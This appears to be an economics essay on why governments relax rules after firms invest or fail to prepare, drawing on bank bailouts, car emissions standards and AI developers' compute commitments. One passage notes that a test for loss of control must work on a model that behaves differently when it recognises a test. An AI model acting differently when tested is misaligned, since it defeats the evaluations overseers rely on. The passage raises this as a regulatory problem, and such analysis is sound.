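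Each bank can expect 53.6. If they lend to the same industry, each is worth 60 whether they both survive or both fail. They therefore choose the same industry, and the chance of a joint failure rises from 4% to 20%. In general, a bank gains from matching the other one by

α(1 − α) × (value of a rescue − profit from buying a failed rival)

where α is the chance that its loans succeed. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 × (60 − 20) = 6.4.

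The regulator could reduce what owners gain from a rescue by taking shares in the banks it rescues. If the state took two-thirds, the owners would keep 20, no more than they could make by surviving alone, and they would have no reason to lend to the same industry. But owners with a small stake may prefer bad projects that benefit them personally. If they need to keep half the shares to run the bank properly, a rescue still leaves them with 30, and they still lend to the same industry. Only a promise to sell both banks to outsiders would stop them, but the regulator won't keep it.

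In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, when one bank is larger than the other, the small bank has the stronger reason to copy, because it is rescued if both fail and can't easily buy the large bank if only the large bank fails. They cite evidence that regional American banks followed 24 large ones in lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. This is consistent with the model, but bankers also copy one another to protect their reputations, and they leave open which motive matters more.

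A rescue can create the same incentive even if failed banks have no potential buyers. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, consider banks that borrow for short periods to fund long investments. This lets them grow, but leaves them short of cash in a crisis. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but this affects the whole economy. Low rates also fund poor projects elsewhere and damage the central bank's credibility, and this harm is the same whether the cut saves two banks or twenty. The central bank therefore won't cut rates to save a few banks, but has little choice when nearly all of them are in trouble.

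When other banks are reckless, a cautious bank therefore gives up profit without becoming much safer. In their words, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." The more risk some banks take, the more attractive risk becomes to the others. Breaking up large banks doesn't change this, because the effect depends on how much risk banks take as a group. In the model, the best remedy is to limit short-term debt before a crisis. The limit works even if banks expect a rescue, much as a ban on building on a flood plain works even if people expect levees.

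Acharya and Yorulmazer collect estimates of what past rescues cost governments. Bailing out American savings institutions in the late 1980s cost $180 billion, or 3.2% of a year's national output. The figures are 6.4% for Sweden, 8% for Finland and 16.8% for Spain, and one cross-country study puts the cost at 12.8%. The value to banks of expecting a rescue also depends on how likely a rescue seemed and how much of the money went to owners rather than depositors. As a rough illustration, if a rescue costing 12.8% of output had an assumed one-in-twenty chance of happening each year, the expected support would be worth about 0.6% of output a year to banks and their creditors together.

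### How much AI developers have committed

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, when it amended its share prospectus on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An earlier filing put the figure at $895.4 billion. Of the new total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

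Not all of this is sunk. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total, about a quarter, depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate. But KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a confidential version of the prospectus with a smaller total, most of it in contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so most of the money has not been spent.

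A payment that a developer can't escape is a sunk cost for the developer, even if it isn't due until 2035. It isn't necessarily a sunk cost for society, because some of the data centres haven't been built yet, and the finished ones can run existing models or serve other companies' customers. Most of that computing power therefore remains useful if a rule blocks one model.

The sums are also large enough to affect whole economies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, finds that AI investment "has supported global growth". It calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305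 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings.

*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bank's figure of just over $4 trillion for the total potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The figure counts debts, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, and is not an estimate of losses.

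### Would governments relax a safety rule to protect the investment?

The Bank's findings point to a possible motive for governments to relax a rule. Training costs don't affect the government's last decision in the release game, but debts do if holding back a model would cause defaults that hurt other people. If an unsafe model is worth 100 and would do 70 of harm, and late safeguards cost 50, the government would insist on the safeguards. If the delay also caused 25 of financial damage elsewhere, the safeguards would in effect cost 75, more than the harm they prevent, and the government would allow the model's release without them. Developers and lenders can bring about this outcome by borrowing more.

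Relaxing a rule also needs no public money. The Bank notes that rising government debt leaves states less able to respond to future shocks. A finance ministry that could not afford to bail out an AI company might still be willing to let it release a product early.

Farhi and Tirole's argument about numbers partly applies here. Suppose enforcing a rule would cause a social loss of 10 for each heavily indebted developer. Relaxing it would cause a loss of 15 from reduced credibility, however many developers benefit, plus 6 in expected harm for each of them. With three such developers, the loss is 30 from enforcing the rule and 33 from relaxing it, so the government enforces it. With four, the losses are 40 and 39, so the government relaxes it. Each developer therefore has a reason to want the others to be heavily indebted too.

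But if the expected harm is 12 per developer instead of 6, enforcing the rule does less damage than relaxing it, however many developers there are. Relaxing an AI safety rule for more developers releases a larger number of dangerous models, so the harm from leniency rises along with the loss from enforcement. Having many developers makes enforcement less likely only when the expected harm from each one is fairly small.

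Developers also have ordinary reasons to make similar bets. EconoTimes reports that Amodei said Anthropic made its commitments because it has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows the demand, and customers would go to competitors if capacity ran short. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. Companies racing for customers would behave this way even if they expected governments to enforce every rule, so the size of the investment isn't evidence that anyone is counting on leniency.

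Sunk investment can also make a government stricter. Before a developer builds its data centres, it can threaten to build them in another country if the safety rules are too burdensome. Once they are built, the threat is weaker, and the government can tighten the rules with less fear of losing the industry. This incentive to tighten, like the incentive to tax capital once factories exist, counteracts the motive to relax the rules.

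The comparison with banks is weakest in what the government offers. A rescue gives money to a firm that can't pay its debts, whereas relaxing a safety rule lets a firm sell something sooner, which helps only if the rule was why it was short of money. If customers want less AI than developers have planned for, dropping every safety rule won't pay for the unused data centres. A government worried about a collapse in AI investment would then have to offer loans or guarantees, and could do so while keeping the safety rules.

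The timing of the harm also differs. By the time a regulator considers a rescue, the bad loans have already failed, and the main question is how to limit the damage. When a government considers relaxing a safety rule, much of the harm is still to come, and the government's decision may cause it. The Bank's November report also gives financial reasons for caution. It says that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control, and that advances in AI are making cyberattacks and operational failures a greater threat to financial stability. The report therefore gives a finance ministry arguments for keeping a rule as well as for dropping it.

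A safety duty need not bankrupt anyone, either. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic held $131 billion, nearly twice what its commitments require over the first twelve months. EconoTimes reports that the company plans around a low-growth scenario so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, and a delayed release would cause a similar shortfall. After its models were shut down for eighteen days in June, it still took in $16.8 billion the following quarter, about 45% more than the quarter before.

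The margin may shrink, because Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and it will depend on rising revenue to meet them. A rule that delays a model by a few weeks would still cost little by comparison, but one that kept the newest models off the market for a year could threaten a company that had borrowed money expecting to sell them.

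## Relaxing a rule because firms have not prepared: car emissions standards

Governments are tempted to relax some rules because firms have failed to develop the technology to meet them, whereas the temptation to cut a carbon tax or rescue banks comes from what firms have already built. Firms can't meet a technology-forcing standard cheaply when the government sets it, so the standard depends on their inventing a cheaper way to comply. If they haven't done so by the deadline, the government must either enforce the standard at great expense or relax it. A firm that would rather not comply can therefore weaken the rule by doing too little research.

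*Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous technology-forcing law in US history. The law set limits on car exhaust that no existing device could meet and left carmakers to find a way to meet them. Carmakers won several delays but eventually cut their cars' emissions, so a theory of why firms hold back from preparing also has to explain why these firms did not hold back completely.

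### A firm that is unsure of relief

In the release game, the developer either bought safeguards or didn't, and it knew what the government would do. In Kleit's model, which circulated in 1988 and appeared in a journal in 1992, a firm chooses how much to improve and doesn't know what the government will do. As before, a firm's early improvement F costs aF², its late improvement H costs bH², and society values each unit at v.

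Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and v = 4. Each extra unit costs more than the one before, so it is best to split the work between early and late, doing each until its marginal cost reaches 4. That gives 2 units early and 1 late, so the government sets the standard at 3. The firm spends 4 on early work and 2 on late work, society values the result at 12, and the net gain is 6.

Suppose the deadline arrives and the firm has done nothing. Making it produce all 3 units late would cost 18 and bring benefits worth 12, a loss of 6. If the government cut the standard to 1, producing that unit late would cost 2 and bring benefits worth 4, a gain of 2. A government that cares about the country's welfare would rather cut the standard.

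In Kleit's account, however, the firm doesn't know whether anyone in government is able to do that. An agency runs the programme, and its budget and prestige depend on a congressional committee whose members fought for the standard, so it always wants to enforce. The chief executive weighs the welfare of the whole country and would grant relief, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. If p is the chance that the executive can step in, the firm's expected cost is

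aF² + p × bH² + (1 − p) × b(S − F)²

where S is the standard of 3 and H is the single late unit that the firm must still produce after relief. The firm keeps this cost lowest by choosing

F = b(1 − p)S / (a + b(1 − p))

| Chance of relief | Early improvement | What society gains from relief at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 8 |

An even chance of relief reduces a firm's early effort by only a quarter, because a firm that skimps faces a large bill if the agency enforces the rule. Even with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement, the firm still makes a quarter of the best effort. The rule fails completely only when the firm is certain of relief. The last column also shows that the government gains little by excusing a small shortfall and a great deal by excusing a large one.

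### Refusing relief to protect a reputation

Those figures apply to a firm with a single deadline. Kleit's full game has two deadlines, which gives the executive a reason to refuse relief even when it would help. If the executive grants relief at the first deadline, the firm learns that the executive has the power to do so and makes no early effort to meet the second. A refusal leaves the firm unsure whether the executive has that power, or even convinced that the agency is in charge.

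With the same numbers, a firm that thinks relief is impossible makes 2 units of improvement early for the second deadline. These are worth 8 and cost 4, so granting relief the first time can reduce society's net benefit by about 4 later. Relief is worth that loss only if the firm has made less than about 0.6 units of early improvement.

The firm can work this out too, so it has no reason to miss the standard by a little. It either prepares in full or falls so far short that an executive with the power to grant relief will do so. Kleit calculates that at these costs the firm prepares in full only if it puts the chance of relief below 46.6%. The second deadline can therefore raise or lower early effort for the first, depending on how likely the firm thinks relief is. At a 40% chance, early effort rises from about 1.6 units to 2, while at 50% it falls from 1.5 units to about 0.6.

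Reputation also matters less to an impatient government. Kleit's example is an executive who faces an election and cares more about satisfying voters today than tomorrow. If the government weights next period's welfare about a fifth as much as this period's, the firm prepares fully only when it thinks relief is less than 17% likely. Reputation gives the government no reason to refuse relief at the last deadline, because there are no later decisions for it to affect.

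Kleit concludes that governments may need to be less "reasonable" if they want firms to take such standards seriously. In the model, that means leaving the decision with an agency that will enforce the standard even when enforcement does more harm than good. The drawback is that the agency would also enforce the standard against a firm that had tried hard and failed.

### A rival who is ready

Kleit's model has one firm, and similar results hold for many firms with identical costs. Yao's *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988) also treats the industry as a single decision maker. According to Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), Yao shows that such an industry invests too little if the regulator doesn't know how much it could invent. Such a regulator can't easily tell whether an industry failed because it didn't try or because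 it was unlucky. Success also has a drawback for the industry, because the regulator learns from it that a stricter standard is feasible.

Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, argue that firms can force a regulator to void a planned rule altogether by refusing to invest. They find that tradeable permits can solve this problem, but an emissions tax may not.

Puller shows that competition can reverse the incentive. A firm that has found a cheap way to comply may want a strict standard, because the standard costs its rivals more. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms then compete for customers.

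In Puller's example with a monopoly, the best policy would remove 93% of the pollution from each unit of output. A regulator who can commit to a standard achieves 90%, while one who can't commit achieves only 77%, because the monopolist does no research. With two competing firms, the best policy would remove 99%, and the regulator achieves 98% with commitment and 97% without. Neither firm holds back on research, because its rival could then move ahead and lead the regulator to set a stricter standard.

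This depends on firms keeping their discoveries to themselves. If 60% of each firm's technology leaks to the other, research falls to a quarter of its original level, and if 80% leaks, it stops. The result also depends on how much the firms' compliance costs differ. When the difference is small, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive, which removes the lower-cost firm's reason to innovate. When it is large, that firm may innovate heavily to drive its rival out of the market, and research can then be greater without commitment than with it. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the assumptions about costs and demand.

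Some companies appear to have wanted strict rules for this reason. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, while smaller producers lagged far behind. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs and announced that it would begin phasing them out a year early.

But a company that is ahead wants the rule that suits it, which may not be the best rule for the public. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's regulators how to make cleaner petrol cheaply, and they adopted a standard that overlapped with its research. Unocal had not told them it was seeking patents on that research. Courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patents.

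### The carmakers' deadlines

In 1969, the year before the American government set the 1970 limits, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. A consent decree, a court order that the parties agree to, then barred the industry from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left an "information vacuum" in which nobody knew what current technology could do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to find out through its own assessments and hearings.

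Congress passed the new limits in December 1970. 1975-model cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the 1970 limits allowed, and nitrogen oxides had to fall by a similar proportion a year later. The law also had what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch": the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if the technology was unavailable, the suspension was essential to the public interest, and the company had made "all good faith efforts" to comply. The good-faith condition rules out a suspension for a company that falls short on purpose, as the firm in Kleit's model does. Because Congress wrote these terms in advance, a suspension that met them carried out the original plan and was not time-inconsistent.

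Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for suspensions in 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had covered the required 50,000 miles, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The agency still refused them that May, predicting that the companies could improve their catalytic converters in time. It added that they could sell a narrower range of cars as long as they met basic demand.

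In February 1973 the court sent the decision back. It held that wrongly refusing a suspension was riskier than wrongly granting one, because of the "grave economic consequences" of refusal. The automobile industry supported about 28% of American nonfarm workers. The same difficulty arises in Kleit's model, where enforcing the rule against an industry that is still unprepared at the deadline may do more harm than good.

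On 11 April 1973, the EPA suspended the limits for a year and set interim limits in their place (reproduced in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). California, with about a tenth of national sales, got stricter limits than other states so that every manufacturer would have to fit catalytic converters there and learn to mass-produce them. Ford and General Motors had themselves proposed starting in California, but Chrysler was more pessimistic.

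| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original goal for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| After the 1977 amendments | 0.41 by 1980 | 3.4 by 1981 | 1.0 by 1981 |

Even the relaxed national limits roughly halved permitted hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions in a single year. But in June 1975 President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, which would have further delayed the original ones (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). That September, White House staff met each of the four American manufacturers to discuss suspensions of two, three or five years (Gorog, *Meeting with Automotive Representatives on Emission Standards*,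 1975). In 1977 Congress postponed the original limits to five or six years after their original dates and permanently loosened the one for nitrogen oxides.

Firms' lack of preparation was only one reason for the delay. According to a White House (1975) fact sheet, hearings had established that catalytic converters produced sulfuric acid. A government that postpones a rule because the remedy may be harmful is responding to new information.

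Almost every manufacturer fitted catalytic converters in 1975 and a more advanced type between 1979 and 1981, according to the California Air Resources Board. The limit on nitrogen oxides later fell to 0.07 grams per mile. Kleit concedes that the simple prediction that firms never invest and the government never enforces is "apparently untrue", because the companies did install the devices after winning some delay. This record fits firms that are unsure of relief better than firms that are certain of it. But the evidence that the companies held back on purpose is weak. The 1969 allegation ended in an agreed order, and the EPA's 1972 decision did not settle whether they had acted in good faith.

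### Patents, airbags and fuel economy

Patents are a rough measure of how hard companies were trying to develop emission controls. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, counted 2,098 American patents on car emission controls that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade, stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s and then rose again. The paper also compared applications with the estimated cost of the required equipment. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two strictest laws. In 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the limits, the relationship was weakly negative.

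One would expect this if companies worked hardest when they thought the government meant to enforce the standards. But patenting began to fall before the 1977 delay. Companies may have seen the delay coming or finished the main work. Lee and colleagues think the industry may have already developed the more advanced converter by the mid-1970s but doubted that it could perfect it in time.

For comparison, in 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told carmakers to install automatic crash protection, such as airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then gave up. Airbags returned in the late 1980s, largely because buyers had become willing to pay for safety.

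Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, cite the economists Gerard and Lave, who argue that carmakers took the EPA more seriously than the safety agency because the EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, while the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. If so, Kleit is wrong to assume that an agency always wants to enforce, and a rule's credibility depends on who has the power to delay it. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso object that this explanation leaves out how complex each technology was to develop. They also counted 6,357 safety patents, which rose and fell at much the same times as emissions patents, although the airbag rule was much less successful. Patenting may therefore reflect the general pressure for regulation more than the credibility of any particular deadline.

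Fuel economy is Kleit's clearest example of relief. In 1975 Congress set standards for 1978 and later years. Carmakers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only when the affected model years were about to begin. If it had refused, carmakers would have had no time to redesign their cars and would have had to sell fewer of the less efficient ones. The late decision kept them uncertain for as long as possible. According to Puller, General Motors and Ford generally opposed the standard of 27.5 miles per gallon, while Chrysler, which had stopped making most of its large cars, favoured a higher one. The 27.5 standard was still in place two decades later.

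### AI duties that depend on inventions

None of these economists wrote about AI, so applying their models to it extends their work. Most current AI duties are not technology-forcing. Any developer can publish a safety framework or report an incident, so none could plausibly claim to be unable to comply. The problem would arise with stronger rules, such as Amodei's proposal to block models that fail external tests.

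Such a rule depends more on invention for some dangers than for others. Developers already have filters against requests for help with cyberattacks, but Lifland expects reliable alignment of superintelligent AI to take many years of work, so a rule requiring it would be fully technology-forcing. In Kleit's calculations, the highest tolerable chance of relief is 54.5% if late work costs the same as early work, but 42.6% if it costs six times as much. Developers must therefore be surest of enforcement for the safeguards that are hardest to add late.

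AI developers could also leave the government without a way to measure compliance. The EPA could prescribe its own test for exhaust, and any laboratory with a car could run it. A test for loss of control has to work even on a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the people best placed to develop such a test work for the companies it would constrain. If they don't do so, the government may have to postpone the rule, much as the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI until technical standards were available.

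### Holding back, or pulling ahead

A few large developers could hold back on preparing without any agreement among themselves. Each would only need to see that the others were unprepared and conclude that the government would not block every leading model at once. Developers also know far more than regulators about what safety research could achieve, which is the condition that matters in Yao's model.

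Some safety research also makes a product better, so developers have a reason to do it even without enforcement. Customers want a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private, and this kind of safety resembles the airbag, which spread once buyers would pay for it. Preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon is more like exhaust control, because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't buy the product. Developers are more likely to neglect that work if they expect no enforcement.

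Outside suppliers can also reveal what an industry's own firms keep quiet. In the patent study, makers of catalysts and other components responded to the strict car laws, as did the carmakers. Independent researchers and testing companies could do the same for AI, but outside researchers often need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model closely, whereas a catalyst maker could buy a car.

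A safeguard does more good if every developer uses it, which is a reason to share safety research. The consent decree shows what a government loses when companies can't pool what they know. But a developer that shares its methods gives up the advantage it would have under a strict rule. Puller's remedy for joint research ventures would also suit AI. Companies could do research together as long as each remained free to do its own, because a joint venture that did all the research could become a way to suppress it.

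A developer that is ahead on safety has a commercial reason to want enforcement. Anthropic's delay to its next model and Amodei's call for a release rule resemble DuPont's conduct. A company sincerely concerned about the danger would do the same things, so the conduct alone doesn't reveal the motive. Whatever its motive, the company would lose if the government relaxed the rule, and it could tell the government what its rivals are capable of.

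Whether a prepared company makes enforcement credible depends on how much of the market it can serve. In 1973 Honda and Mazda planned to sell cars that met very low emissions limits without catalytic converters, but the EPA accepted that they couldn't replace Detroit's output by 1975. An AI company can serve a rival's customers without building new factories if it has enough spare computing power. A prepared AI developer could therefore do more to make enforcement credible than a prepared carmaker did.

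Reputation could also help, because a government deals with the same few AI developers every few months, and excusing one model would affect what they expect for many later ones. But Kleit's mechanism requires developers to doubt that anyone can grant relief. They have little reason for doubt where one administration can impose and lift restrictions by itself, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A government would also see little value in its reputation for strictness if it believed the next model would decide a race with a rival country, because it would expect no later decision to matter.

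## How disagreement, elections, new information and lobbying differ from time inconsistency

Governments relax rules for many reasons besides the one Kydland and Prescott described. A party that always disliked the rule may win an election. Tests may show less danger than expected, the industry may grow too powerful to resist, or a rival country may catch up. All of these can look like time inconsistency, because the government announces a safety rule, firms keep investing, and the government then relaxes it. But binding the government, which can solve time inconsistency, would do harm if the rule turned out to be a mistake.

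### Two published divisions

Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009), in *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, separate three reasons why a government may fail to carry out a long-term plan. The first is time inconsistency, which they argue would affect even a single world government with no elections or rivals. Cutting emissions takes more than half a century, and there will always be more pressing uses for the money, so people would doubt the government's resolve and invest too little. They then add domestic politics. A real government has to keep its supporters, and people who favour an emissions target often oppose the measures needed to reach it. Finally, they add other countries, which benefit from one country's cuts without making any of their own. They call this the anarchy problem, because no authority above states can enforce an agreement.

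Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, attribute investors' uncertainty about future regulation to strategic interaction between governments and firms, new information about climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and political volatility.

The two lists overlap, since strategic interaction includes the problem Kydland and Prescott described and political volatility is part of domestic politics. Brunner and colleagues also list learning, which Hovi and colleagues set aside in a footnote, where they accept that a government may revise a plan that new information has made inadequate. Only Hovi and colleagues list rivalry between states. Neither list has a separate entry for lobbying.

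Hovi and colleagues also use the term "time inconsistency" more broadly than Kydland and Prescott's argument requires. One of their examples is a person who plans to exercise regularly but would rather skip any given session. Nobody else acts on the expectation that this person will skip it, so the example has no equivalent of the families who build on the flood plain. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews 72 articles and mentions Australia and the United States as examples of time-inconsistent behaviour. Both countries have alternated between governments with opposing climate policies, so elections explain at least some of their reversals.

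Under the narrower definition, each cause needs its own test. The tests below draw on this literature, but none of these authors proposed them.

### Disagreement and elections

The test for a change in preferences is whether the people in power would still drop the rule if no developer had yet invested anything or missed a chance to prepare. If they would, they don't want the rule. A time-inconsistent government would announce the same rule again if it could start afresh.

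The way a government relaxes a rule sometimes shows whether it still wants the rule. A government that exempts finished models but keeps the rule for models not yet in training still wants it, because one that had turned against the rule would have no reason to keep it for anyone. In 1977 the US Congress postponed its limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars, which suggests that it still wanted them, but permanently loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides, which suggests that it had changed its mind. This sign can mislead, because a government may also postpone a rule to abandon it quietly.

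Firms' behaviour is a poorer guide, because a developer may act the same way whether it expects a new government to scrap the rule or the present one to relent. In the release game, the government needs nothing to bind it when the harm is 120. But suppose the opposition has promised to scrap the rule and has a 90% chance of winning an election before the model is finished. Early safeguards cost the developer 10, while skipping them leaves a 10% chance of paying 50 for late ones, an expected cost of 5, so it skips them. It also skips them when the harm is 30 and it expects the present government to relent.

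*Climate Investment Irreversibility* (Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence that firms respond to political risk in this way. It examines contracts between companies, counting joint ventures, research partnerships and equity stakes as hard to reverse, and supply and licensing deals as easier to reverse. Where a country put a price on carbon, firms generally signed more climate contracts of the easier-to-reverse kind. They signed more of the hard-to-reverse kind when the carbon price was higher or the country was more politically stable. This pattern was stronger for expensive technologies such as offshore wind.

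American firms also made more irreversible climate investments under President Biden than under President Trump. The difference was smaller for projects targeted by the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate law. Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute this smaller difference to greater uncertainty about the law's future. The study doesn't isolate the effect of elections, because its stability index measures the risk that a government will be destabilised or overthrown, and the two presidencies differed in many other ways. Still, the results are consistent with firms avoiding sunk investments that depend on a policy the next government may abolish.

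The expectation that a government will lose an election can create time inconsistency even if the government wins. Suppose the harm is 30 and several developers compete. If most of them prepare, the government can block one that didn't, because customers can use the others' models. But if they all expect the opposition to win and scrap the rule, none of them prepares. If the government then wins, no developer has a safe model to offer, and the government may relax a rule it would otherwise have enforced.

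### Can a state with changing governments count as one actor?

These tests treat an election as replacing one government with another that has different aims. But some economists have shown that a state whose governments alternate can behave like one person with inconsistent preferences.

Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider parties that take turns in office and agree about pollution but not about how to spend public money. Each party values a dollar more when it controls the spending. Cutting emissions uses up money that the party in office could spend on its own projects, so it would rather leave the cuts to a later government, which may belong to the other party. The later government reasons in the same way. Harstad and Kessler prove that each government acts like a person who multiplies the value of everything after the present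 by

β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b

Here p is the party's chance of holding power in the future, Δ is the extra value of a dollar to the party in office, and b reflects how much a government values the polluting activity. If a party is certain to stay in office, p and β are both 1 and the problem disappears.

Suppose each party has an even chance of power and Δ is 40% of b, so that β is 0.8. A measure will cost 9 next year and bring a benefit of 10 the year after. This year's government multiplies both figures by 0.8, giving a cost of 7.2 and a benefit of 8, so it announces the measure. Next year the cost is immediate and counts as the full 9, while the benefit still counts as 8, so whichever party is in office drops the measure, although both wanted it a year earlier.

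*Technology and Time Inconsistency* (Harstad 2020) likewise finds that policymakers who fear losing power have time-inconsistent preferences. Differences among citizens can also cause time inconsistency, even if the government never changes. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that if people discount the future at different rates, every efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless one person dictates the result.

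For example, suppose a patient citizen values a benefit next year at 90% of its value today, and one in two years at 81%. For an impatient citizen, the figures are 50% and 25%. A government that averages the two citizens' rates uses 70% and 53%. It will approve a rule that costs 73 next year and brings a benefit of 100 the year after, because today the cost counts as 51 and the benefit as 53. A year later, the cost is immediate and counts as 73, while the benefit is a year away and counts as 70, so the same government, with the same citizens, drops the rule.

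Harstad (2015), in *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, adds that politicians may overvalue the present, as many people do, and that those seeking re-election have to share their voters' impatience. Together, these arguments make a strong case for treating the state as a single actor that can't be trusted to keep its own plans. Kydland and Prescott also wrote of "future policymakers" in the plural, so their argument doesn't require the same people to stay in office.

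But neither numerical example involves firms. The government drops the measure because the cost is closer in time, and would do so even if nobody had built anything. This is the older kind of inconsistency, in which a planner's tastes change as time passes. An AI safety rule could have this problem, and binding the government might help, but the problem would not be evidence that sunk investment had undermined the rule.

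The parties in Harstad and Kessler's model also agree about pollution. If one party wants a rule and the other opposes it, they share no objective by which its repeal would be a failure. A government that binds its successor is then constraining an opponent rather than exercising self-control. Brunner and colleagues accordingly count the loss of flexibility to accommodate new preferences as a disadvantage of commitment.

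A government that relaxes its own rule is not always being time-inconsistent either, because it may have made the rule stricter than it wanted in case it lost the next election. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a model by Urpelainen (2012) in which a green government that fears defeat adopts stronger climate policies than it would if it expected to stay in power. If it then wins, it may have reason to ease the policy, because the danger it was guarding against has passed.

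Treating the state as one actor is a reasonable simplification for predicting what developers do, because a developer deciding whether to pay for safeguards cares how likely the rule is to survive, whoever might repeal it. The simplification is reasonable for judging whether relaxing the rule was a failure only if successive governments wanted the rule for much the same reasons.

### New information

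Governments nearly always learn something between announcing a rule and enforcing it, so new information alone doesn't rule out time inconsistency. A more useful test is whether the government that announced the rule would have included the exception from the start if it had thought of it.

The two examples of testing in the release game lead to opposite conclusions. In the example where tests would show a harm of either 0 or 60, the developer paid for early safeguards even though it knew that a harmless model would be excused. This exception does no damage, and the government would have been happy to include it in its original announcement.

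When the harm was usually 20 but occasionally 1,020, the developer skipped early safeguards because it could expect to be excused in the mild cases. The government would therefore have refused to include the exception when it announced the rule. If it later excuses a model because a test showed a harm of only 20, it is being time-inconsistent, even though the result is genuine and nobody could have known it earlier.

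The same reasoning applies when the new information is about the firms. A government may discover at the deadline that no developer is ready. But a rule that promised relief to any unready developer would encourage all of them not to prepare, which is why the Clean Air Act required carmakers to show good faith before they could get a suspension.

Economic models of how to regulate a technology while learning about it help to show which exceptions belong in a plan. According to Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) support a precautionary approach, in which regulators who can learn about harms in a laboratory should do so before letting the industry grow. Loosening an initially strict rule as reassuring results arrive would then be part of the plan.

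Society often discovers a technology's effects only by using it. Callander reports that Gans (2024) works out when a government should let the industry grow despite the risks, and finds that it should sometimes speed up adoption to learn sooner. In that case a government might relax a rule as an experiment. Its reasons for relaxing the rule are then harder to separate, because the wider use that produces the evidence also brings more investment. By the time a government knows whether the technology is dangerous, firms and their customers may depend on it.

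*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) offers a way to distinguish learning from other reasons for changing a rule. In its model, a developer learns privately about a technology, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is to let the developer experiment freely up to a hard limit, much as in the regulatory sandboxes that governments use to try out financial products. If the regulator learns too, the limit should move only when the regulator's own beliefs about safety change. So if the limit would have moved just because firms had built more, with the regulator's beliefs unchanged, the cause isn't learning.

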